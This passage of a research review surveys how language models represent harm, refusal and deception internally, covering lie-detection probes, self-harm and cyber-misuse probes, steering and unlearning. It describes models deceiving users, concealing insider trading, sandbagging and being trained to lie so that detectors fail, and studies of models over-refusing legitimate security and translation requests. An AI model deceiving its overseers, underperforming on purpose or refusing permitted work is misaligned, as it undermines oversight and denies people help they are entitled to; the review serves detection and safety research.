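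However, as with the probes, the model may have learned to recognise the datasets instead of the harms. Its 99% refusal rate on cybersecurity, well above the original 67%, is consistent with refusing anything that resembles its examples. Testing the categories on prompts from new sources would help settle this.

Mushtaq and colleagues also compared each target category's main direction at layer 5 of Mistral with the activations for the other categories. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety activations, and the safety direction was similar to the activations for every other category. This pattern matches where refusals weakened. It is the most direct link between the geometry of named harms and the spread of behaviour changes from one harm to another, but it covers only two target categories, and shared wording could contribute to the similarity.

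Training can weaken refusal even when none of the data is harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reworded harmless requests to make a model more or less likely to refuse them, then trained it on each set with the same harmless answers. Before training, the model refused 6% of the requests in one set and 88% in another. After training, its harmfulness score on held-out harmful requests was 0.96 points higher with the second set than with the first. Training on the original wording left the score almost unchanged from its starting value of 1.01. Learning to stop refusing harmless requests therefore made the model more willing to answer harmful ones. This fits the evidence that different harms share the last steps towards refusal. The model apparently also uses those steps for harmless requests that sound harmful.

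### Whether safety training spreads as well

Good behaviour also seems to spread from one domain to another. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so training in another domain was better at suppressing the broader misalignment than at removing the original behaviour.

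Askin and colleagues found the same broad recovery with their 12 combinations of topic and task. For most combinations, training on good answers from that one alone brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The task therefore mattered less for recovery than for the original spread of misalignment.

Such quick recoveries may reflect superficial features of the data more than a lasting change in the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore a model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

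None of these experiments shows that teaching a model to refuse malware also teaches it to refuse hate speech. The repaired models had already been through general safety training, so the good examples may only have restored what that training had taught. Mushtaq and colleagues did use refusals, but they mixed examples from all the other categories, so we cannot tell whether refusals in one category protected another. To test this directly, researchers could take a model with no safety training, teach it to refuse a single category, and measure its refusals in the rest. They should also include harmless requests on related subjects, because a model that refuses hate speech after training on malware might also have started to refuse ordinary questions about computer security.

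## Deception, self-harm and cyber misuse as test cases

What makes a case harmful depends on the type of harm. A false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. A question about suicide may come from someone who wants to die or from someone trying to keep a friend alive. The same security advice can help an attacker or a defender. A model could therefore represent the subject of each harm clearly without representing what makes a particular case harmful.

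### Two kinds of deception

A user may ask a model for help deceiving someone else, for example with a fraudulent investment offer. A model may also deceive its own user by saying something it takes to be false. Either can happen without the other, since a model can help with a fraud while being honest with the person it is helping, or lie about its own abilities when nobody has made a harmful request.

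Helping with fraud is one of the ordinary harm categories, and its residual had little effect in Park and colleagues' experiments. Research on models' own lies has developed separately and relies mostly on linear probes. The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how it works. Each training pair contains the same factual statement, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers supply the statement instead of letting the model write it. They train the probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement, and they leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether it turns out to be true.

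This probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. That is still a strong result for such simple training data. But the training labels depend only on the instruction, so the probe may respond to anything the instruction changes.

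### Whether one probe detects many kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, concealment and white lies. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained with the original pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates the benefit because the researchers chose the probes using the test results.

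A fairer test used new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the three best for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance. Many probes also did well on kinds of deception they had not been trained for. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at about 0.85. The model apparently distinguishes some kinds of deception, but fewer than 16.

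In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish true from false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others. But the AUROC was only about 0.55, close to chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and when the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that telling the truth broke the instruction.

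A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Two kinds of lie may therefore still have something in common when probes transfer poorly between them, because a probe trained on one kind may have learned mostly what is specific to it. To find the specific parts, Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked in every domain and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe was accurate in its own domain and near chance in the others. The structure of truth in this model is thus much like the one Park and colleagues propose for harm, with specific parts around a shared core.

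The specific directions were also more useful for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with them raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which probably favoured directions computed from factual statements.

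The same experiments give a reason to be careful with cosines. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, where a probe's weights barely affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine between two probes' weights, w and u, by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cosΣ(w, u) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu)

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine between the probes is −0.8, which suggests that they do nearly opposite things. Weighting each coordinate by its variance gives a cosine of 91/109, or about 0.83, which is also the correlation between the probes' scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Studies of harm directions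 generally report the ordinary cosine, so two harms may be more or less alike than the published value suggests.

### Lying on instruction and lying without one

A model that deceives in real use will usually do so without an instruction to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive. Over the answer tokens, the directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% balanced accuracy, and the best result for probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones was 89%. Probes trained to distinguish fabrication from omission transferred well only from spontaneous to instructed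 lies. Those trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions, but those trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

At the position just before the answer, the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 or less. Directions from this position worked best for steering, yet subtracting either one reduced spontaneous lying. In scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, 97% of answers became honest after subtracting the instructed direction and 86% after subtracting the spontaneous one, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of scenarios was small, and Luikham steered at earlier layers than the one where these cosines were measured. Still, the result resembles the earlier finding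 that several perpendicular directions can control refusal.

Lie detectors based on activations or word probabilities do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance on mathematics questions, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they knew the truth. Three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is guessing. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

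The most encouraging evidence for a signal shared across lies comes from *Rift* (2026), a study of small models. Probes trained on role-played lies detected lies told in a bluffing game, even in models from a different family, and probes trained on English lies detected lies in four other languages perfectly. However, the models had been instructed to tell all of these lies, and controls for answer length gave mixed results. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that there may be no mechanism common to all lies, and expects models to implement lower-level kinds of deception separately. The poor results on trained models fit that expectation, though the probes may instead have missed a common signal.

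### Obedience and wording

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that a common signal is easy to miss. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, and tested whether probes ranked true answers above false ones. In a stricter version, they placed both answers after the same instructions for the role. A separate test paired a correct answer that broke a formatting rule with a wrong answer that followed it. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

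| What the probe learned from | True and false answers under different instructions | Both under the same role | True answers break a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

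The first three probes seem to treat breaking a rule as a sign of dishonesty. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this, using training examples in which the obedient answer is wrong. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play data, which it had not been trained on. The activations contained information about truth that the other probes had not separated from obedience.

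Harm probes could make a similar mistake and partly detect forbidden content, a possibility that the pruning results for financial advice also raised.

Deception and harm overlap most closely in a test where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied these lies in four models in *The Geometry of Lies*. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916. To remove that clue, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions computed from deceptive and honest role-play now detected lies no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen.

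Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a direction for knowledge. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same scripted denial to each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Since it came from general questions, it probably detects whether the model knows something, not whether that knowledge is dangerous. But the answerable and unanswerable questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

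### Deception compared with harm and refusal

No published study seems to have compared a direction for a model's own lies with its directions for harmful requests or refusal. Reblitz-Richardson made a similar comparison for moral judgement. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, and less than a fifth of the harm direction lay in the subspace for moral distinctions. Adding a direction for lying to such a comparison would be fairly easy.

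The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examined why steering a model towards traits such as power-seeking also makes it less safe, and identified a component of each steering vector that caused the loss of safety. The components for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 and overlapped within the subspace for refusal. Steering towards sycophancy raised the average success rate of attacks by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the components for three other traits reduced that increase to 4.7 points and left the sycophancy intact. Changing how honestly a model treats its user can therefore weaken refusal, but much of that effect seems removable.

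This is only indirect evidence, because a sycophantic answer is not always a lie. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that making a model more factually accurate can affect its refusals, but factual errors are not necessarily lies either. A direct test could use conversations in which the request is either fraudulent or harmless and the model's answer is either honest or dishonest. Researchers could then compute one direction for fraud and another for lying from the same data, and check whether steering along either one affects the other.

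### Self-harm and the person asking

With self-harm, the person at risk is usually the user, so refusing can be the wrong response even when the model correctly detects the danger. Someone in crisis may ask for support or for a means of self-harm, and a worried parent's question may be worded much like either request. The ten-category probes by Howard and colleagues identified suicide and self-harm prompts accurately, but the task did not require distinguishing these cases.

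In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained self-harm probes on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using the activation at the last token of social media posts. On one dataset, the best probes for each model had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. On another, whose labels the researchers consider cleaner, the range was 0.92 to 0.97. AUROC therefore depended more on the dataset than on the model.

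On the harder dataset, false alarms came mostly from mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The probes missed posts that used figurative language or mentioned news, legal matters or popular culture. They seem to have relied heavily on crisis vocabulary and only partly on whether the writer was in distress. This may be a limit of the probes rather than the models, as it was for the lie probes that confused truth with obedience.

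Accuracy was highest at or near the last layer in all four models. The difference-of-means direction also changed across layers, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network, so an intervention that uses an early-layer direction in a late layer would probably not act on the intended representation.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also measured how well the difference-of-means direction separates the posts by itself. They used Cohen's d, the distance between the two average scores divided by the typical spread within each group. In Gemma-3-4B, d was 1.18 on the cleaner dataset. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of

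Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.80

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The trained probe reached 0.97. The researchers conclude that Gemma's signal is spread across the activation space instead of lying in one direction. But a linear probe also scores posts along a single direction, namely its weights. The gap shows only that the difference of means is a poor choice of direction here, perhaps because posts also vary along it for unrelated reasons. A weak difference-of-means direction for self-harm would thus be poor evidence that a model lacks a linear representation of it.

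*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether individual risk factors have their own features in models that detect suicidal thoughts, or share features with other concepts. These detectors only have to classify posts, while a chat model also has to choose a response. To test whether a chat model represents intent, researchers would need messages that use the same crisis vocabulary but come from users who want support, want to help someone else, or want a means of self-harm. They would also need to score supportive answers separately from refusals, because a model that stops refusing could be either offering help or providing the means.

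### Attack and defence

Security requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders use the same tools and largely the same knowledge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes nevertheless detect cyber misuse about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro does when prompted to look for it, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The new designs can handle long prompts, on which older kinds of probe failed. But prompts written to bypass safeguards and conversations over several turns remain difficult, and the new probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

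This is good evidence that activations contain information useful for detecting misuse. But the comparison uses a combined error score that includes ordinary traffic unrelated to security as well as difficult harmless prompts, so a good score does not establish how well the probes distinguish an attack from the corresponding defence.

Schwarz tested this distinction more directly, with pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. Ordinary harm directions ranked these requests much less well than they ranked general prompts. Probes trained on the pairs themselves had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. But classifiers trained only on word or character counts from the same pairs reached about 0.95, and adding activations to text classifiers did not measurably improve them. The wording alone therefore largely distinguished the harmful requests from the legitimate ones.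 These results pool ten categories with only seven pairs in each, so they are weak evidence about security requests.

A better direction also helped without any training on the pairs. Schwarz used a whitened mean difference, which discounts directions along which activations vary a great deal anyway:

v = Σ⁻¹(average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests)

Here, Σ is the covariance of the activations. The resulting directions had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 main pairs, compared with at most 0.860 for the ordinary directions. However, the new directions also came from a much broader collection of over 4,000 requests, so the data may explain as much of the improvement as the formula does. With thresholds set on that collection, this and a related method caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests in the main pairs and flagged 13 to 26% of the legitimate ones. On other sets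 of pairs, they caught 56 to 91% of the harmful requests.

According to Schwarz, whether a request is harmful depends on its text, the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has permission to test a system. A probe can detect intent and context only to the extent that the prompt reveals them. If an employee and an intruder send exactly the same prompt, the model computes the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. A company could separately supply verified information about who has permission.

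Three studies of behaviour help to separate the possible sources of harm, although none measured activations:

| Study | What varies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberDualEval* | The task moves from explaining a flaw, to demonstrating it, to exploiting it | Content |
| *OpenSafeIntent* | The task stays the same but the framing is benign, ambiguous or malicious | Stated purpose |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Students defending live systems use attack terms or say they have permission | Wording and stated context |

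*CyberDualEval* (2026) contains 430 security tasks, each split into these three stages. The topic stays the same within a task, but the output becomes more directly usable in an attack across the stages. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, covering cyber misuse and other harms, and only the framing of intent should change within each set. Computing directions from both datasets in one model would show whether the model represents a dangerous task differently from a malicious purpose.

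Models may not use stated permission sensibly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned competition in which student teams defend computer systems. Models were more likely to refuse legitimate requests when the requests contained terms such as "exploit" or when the user explicitly claimed authorisation. The models may have learned that people often claim permission to get around a refusal. Whatever the reason, a probe trained to predict refusal on such prompts would be a poor measure of harm.

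This may also explain why the malware residual had so little effect in Park and colleagues' experiments. If malware differs from ordinary software mainly in what someone will do with it, little may remain after subtracting a matched harmless request and the general harm direction.

### How violence differs

A request for help attacking someone usually states the harmful act itself, so the prompt contains more of what decides the case:

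| Harm | What decides whether a case is harmful | Whether activations could represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying by the model | What the model takes to be true | Yes, because it concerns the model's own knowledge |
| Self-harm | What the user wants and needs | Only as far as the conversation reveals it |
| Cyber misuse | What the answer enables, who will use it and with what permission | The requested task, but not unstated facts about the user |
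| Violence | Mainly the act requested | Usually, though fiction and history use similar words |

The internal evidence partly fits this difference. Violence was close to general harm throughout the training of OLMo 3, and the residual for hate, harassment and violence had one of the largest effects in the experiments by Park and colleagues. But being close to general harm did not make violence especially easy to distinguish from other harms. The ten-category probes did less well on violence than on self-harm, perhaps because violence overlaps with weapons, harassment and other crimes.

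The evidence is also uneven. Lie probes have been tested most widely, including on models with up to a trillion parameters, but they detect something the model does rather than a kind of request. The detailed results for self-harm come from social media posts and models of at most 4 billion parameters. The strong residual for violence may reflect hate and harassment more than violence, since Park and colleagues put all three in the same category.

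## What interventions aimed at one harm do to everything else

Judging an intervention aimed at one harm requires measuring how much it reduces that harm, how it affects other harms, and how much benign ability the model loses. Few experiments report all three. Steering studies usually measure effects on other concepts, but these are often not harms. Studies on removing hazardous knowledge measure benign ability but seldom check whether the model also responds differently to fraud or hate speech. The side effects also depend on whether the intervention changes activations, a trained model's weights, or the training itself.

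### Steering and suppressing single features

In their steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues measured not only how selective each SAE feature was but also how far each concept responded only to its own feature:

independence of concept i = |effect on i of its own feature| / Σ |effect on i of other concepts' features|

This score averaged between 0.23 and 0.76. With a standard SAE in Gemma-2-2B it was about 0.24, so the other features together moved a concept about four times as much as its own feature did. Since there were roughly eight other features, each unrelated feature had on average about half the effect of the concept's own. If harms behave like this, a developer's edit for hate speech could partly undo an earlier edit for malware.

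The effect of steering two features together was the sum of their separate effects, so it would at least be predictable. A developer could then measure each edit's side effects once, without testing every combination.

Part of the problem may be how researchers choose features. Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that best detected each concept in text, and they cite earlier evidence that such features mostly aren't the ones that control the concept in a model's output. A feature that is active on requests for malware may therefore be a poor way to stop the model from writing malware.

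Suppressing a concept seems to work better when the method also knows what to protect. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, removed individual concepts, such as one news topic or one emotion, from Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. They measured selectivity as

ΔAcc = (drop in accuracy on the target) − (average drop on the other concepts)

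Removing sports, for example, scores well only if the model still recognises business, science and world news. The evaluation also included the same difference for the model's confidence, and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

Their method weakens each activation according to how likely it is that the target concept produced it. For an activation x within the target's usual range, the probability and the new value are

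π = p(x | target) / Σ p(x | concept), x′ = (1 − π)x

where the sum covers every concept in the dataset. If the density at x is 0.6 for sports and 0.4 for the other three topics combined, the method keeps 40% of the activation. Full masking, by contrast, sets every strongly associated neuron or feature to zero. The table compares them on news topics in Gemma-2-2B.

| Units changed | Method | Accuracy difference | Confidence difference | Rise in perplexity |
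|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | Partial suppression | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.39 |
| The model's own neurons | Full masking | 0.096 | 0.080 | 16.91 |
| SAE features | Partial suppression | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.23 |
| SAE features | Full masking | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.76 |

Partial suppression was more selective with SAE features than with ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Relying on one measure can be misleading, however. Fully masking SAE features (last row) gave the same difference in accuracy, but the model lost confidence about equally on every topic, and perplexity rose about 20 times as much.

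Fereidouni and colleagues also found that the better the neurons or features separated the concepts, the more selective the removal was, with a correlation of 0.77. In the steering experiments, good separation did not predict selectivity. The choice of concepts may explain the difference. Each news article has one topic, so a model that stops answering "sports" will choose another topic more often, which helps its accuracy on the rest. Every sentence Mueller and colleagues used had a tense, a voice, a sentiment and a subject at once. Harms are more like these attributes than like news topics, since one request can involve both malware and fraud.

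The suppression method also protects only the concepts in its dataset, so an edit that leaves business news intact could still damage an ability the dataset doesn't cover.

Protecting other behaviours makes an edit larger. Suppose that two behaviours depend on an activation through directions w₁ and w₂, and that an edit δ should lower the first by τ without changing the second. Then w₁·δ = −τ and w₂·δ = 0, and the shortest edit that satisfies both has length

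τ / (‖w₁‖ sin θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Without protection, the length is τ/‖w₁‖. At the cosine of 0.917 that Joad and colleagues found for hate speech and help with crimes, leaving one alone while changing the other takes an edit about 2.5 times as long, and a longer edit can do more damage to whatever is not protected. This is only an illustration, because a model's behaviour may not depend on the directions that researchers compute from average activations.

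### Reducing over-refusal without weakening refusal

Over-refusal is a good test of selectivity because developers want to reduce wrong refusals while keeping the correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to perform a task on a given text, such as identifying the sentiment of a violent question. The five tasks were sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions from supplied documents, deciphering codes and rephrasing.

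They computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless tasks that it wrongly refused, using harmless tasks that it completed as the baseline for both. The two directions had a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17. By the formula above, an edit at that angle would need to be only about 10% longer to avoid the harmful-refusal direction, so over-refusal might be fairly easy to change separately.

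Removing the general refusal direction did not have that effect, while steering designed for each task did better:

| | Before | General refusal direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks refused | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The general intervention removed more correct refusals than wrong ones. Task-specific steering eliminated the wrong refusals, but correct refusals still fell by more than half, to 30% of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues rightly describe this as an improvement in precision, but a developer would be unlikely to accept a model that refuses so few harmful requests.

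The overlap between the directions seems to matter more than its size suggests. Their cosine is 0.41, so only about 17% of the over-refusal direction's squared length lies along the general refusal direction, yet removing the general direction cut over-refusals by more than half. The comparison is rough because the researchers removed a direction from layer 11 but measured the cosine at layer 17. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that different kinds of refusal share their last steps.

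Maskey and colleagues attribute the advantage of task-specific steering to how the activations cluster. In the middle layers, prompts cluster mainly by task, so a wrongly refused translation lies close to translations the model completed. Within each cluster, the difference between refusing and answering is small, and its direction varies by task. But prompts for the same task also share a template, so some of the clustering comes from wording. A probe could already identify the task with 80% accuracy in the first layer.

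The evidence for task dependence is also narrower than the number of tasks suggests. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, and the steering results come from single runs on one model. Similar task clusters appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. In an extension to twelve tasks, refusal rates for the same text varied by task. This resembles the finding that emergent misalignment spreads more easily between topics than between tasks.

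*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) removed refusals on politically sensitive topics from a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The model remained safe on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. A refusal to discuss politics may be easier to isolate than a refusal to help with one particular crime, because the reasons for it have less in common with the reasons for refusing other harmful requests.

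*Refusal Steering* also reports that the entries of the steering vector decrease gradually in size, and interprets this as evidence against a single refusal direction. That does not follow, because a single direction can have many nonzero entries, as the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) does. The selective change in behaviour is much better evidence that political refusals are partly separate.

Testing with only plain harmful requests may miss some of an intervention's harmful effects. For example, steering towards sycophancy also made attacks more successful. Tests of a model steered to refuse less should therefore include attacks as well as ordinary harmful requests.

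Another option is to avoid refusal altogether. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a separate vector for each category of harm to move the model towards a safe answer on the same topic (*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*). This could reduce the effects that spread to other harms through shared refusal steps, but the vectors for two harms could still overlap for other reasons.

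### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove what a model knows, whereas the interventions so far mostly change whether it will answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the standard test, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The public release has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

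The WMDP researchers also introduced an unlearning method that became known as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. The first version, then called CUT, trains the model to minimise

L = ‖M′(x_f) − (M(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α‖M′(x_r) − M(x_r)‖²

where M and M′ are activations at one layer before and after unlearning, x_f is text to forget and x_r is text to retain. The first term pushes activations for hazardous text along a vector h, and the second keeps activations for other text where they were. The constants c and α set the size of the push and the weight given to retention. To get h, the researchers subtracted the activations for a prompt describing the model as an expert from those for a prompt describing it as a novice, for example at penetration testing.

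| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the method removed most of the measured hazardous knowledge while lowering the average MMLU score only slightly. The losses were mainly in the subjects closest to the removed material. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. If two of MMLU's 57 subjects lose 30 points each, an equally weighted average falls by only about one point.

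Unlearning worked better when the researchers used general Wikipedia text to preserve the models' other knowledge than when they used the harmless biology and security texts they had collected. Those texts should have protected the neighbouring subjects, but training on them apparently restored some of the knowledge that the method was meant to remove. This is fairly direct evidence that hazardous and harmless knowledge of the same subject are entangled in these models. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

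These experiments are less informative about other harms. The researchers unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, so the results don't show whether removing one affects the other. They also didn't test fraud or hate speech.

A score close to guessing may actually mean that a method has removed too much. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions from WMDP did not test dangerous knowledge. An ideal method would leave the model guessing on the other 108 and answering those 20 as well as before. If its original accuracy on the harmless questions is a, its score should be

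(108 × 25% + 20 × a) / 128

If Zephyr-7B answered the harmless questions as accurately as the full set (42.9%), its ideal accuracy after unlearning would be about 28%. RMU lowered its accuracy to 24.9%, which suggests that RMU also removed harmless security knowledge, consistent with the loss in computer security. The paper's own method lowered Gemma-2-9B from 58% to 37%. The ideal for that model is between about 30%, if it knew the harmless questions no better than the rest, and 37%, if it knew them all.

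*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it brought Zephyr-7B nearly as close to guessing as weight editing did. It too may have suppressed some harmless knowledge, so the problem is probably not limited to weight editing.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tries to prevent such damage with null-space projection. If a layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix W, an update ΔW leaves the result unchanged whenever ΔWx = 0. The method looks for updates that satisfy this condition, at least approximately, for activations from the text to be retained. It can remove hazardous knowledge only to the extent that hazardous text produces activations outside the space spanned by those from the retained text. In tests on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, removing more hazardous knowledge still reduced general ability.

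Standard exams can also miss changes in behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used methods similar to RMU and found that redirecting activations during unlearning can change how truthful a model is, the sentiment of its output and when it refuses. These behaviours have little to do with biology or cybersecurity, so the direction chosen for the activations seems to have effects of its own.

The removal may also be temporary. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when engineers compress a model's weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The WMDP researchers also acknowledged that someone with access to the weights could still train the knowledge back in after RMU. An edit can therefore permanently damage a model's knowledge of computer security, while its protection against misuse may last only until someone alters the model.

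### Keeping knowledge out or in one place

One way to make removal last is to leave the hazardous material out of the model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological threats. A list of keywords such as "pathogen" flagged 8.42% of documents in the main training data and 9.36% in the data for the final stage. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. Another used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

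Filtering the training data reduced the models' hazardous biology knowledge about as well as the best methods applied after training, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with competing safeguards could resist, but they could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt.

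Abilities in neighbouring subjects are a harder test, because many documents about pathogens concern ordinary medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets (its precision). A more lenient filter would keep some of the wrongly flagged documents but let more hazardous ones through.

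Shilov and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps all the text but confines what the model learns from some of it. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small set of weights in every layer for one subject, such as biology:

1. On text labelled as biology, the whole model makes predictions, but training changes only the reserved weights.
2. On text labelled as something else, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
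3. On text with no clear label, training proceeds as usual.
4. After training, engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

The third step matters because labelling always misses some documents. The reserved weights already contain most of the biology, so unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than the other weights. A missed document therefore does less damage than it would with a filter, where the whole model learns from it.

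The researchers tested selective masking by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. The same was true when they measured performance only on the neighbouring subjects. Selective masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

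To see how durable the removal was, they then trained the models on biology again and counted how many tokens it took to restore the original level:

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The advantage of masking over filtering is thus in what the model keeps, since relearning took just as long after strict filtering.

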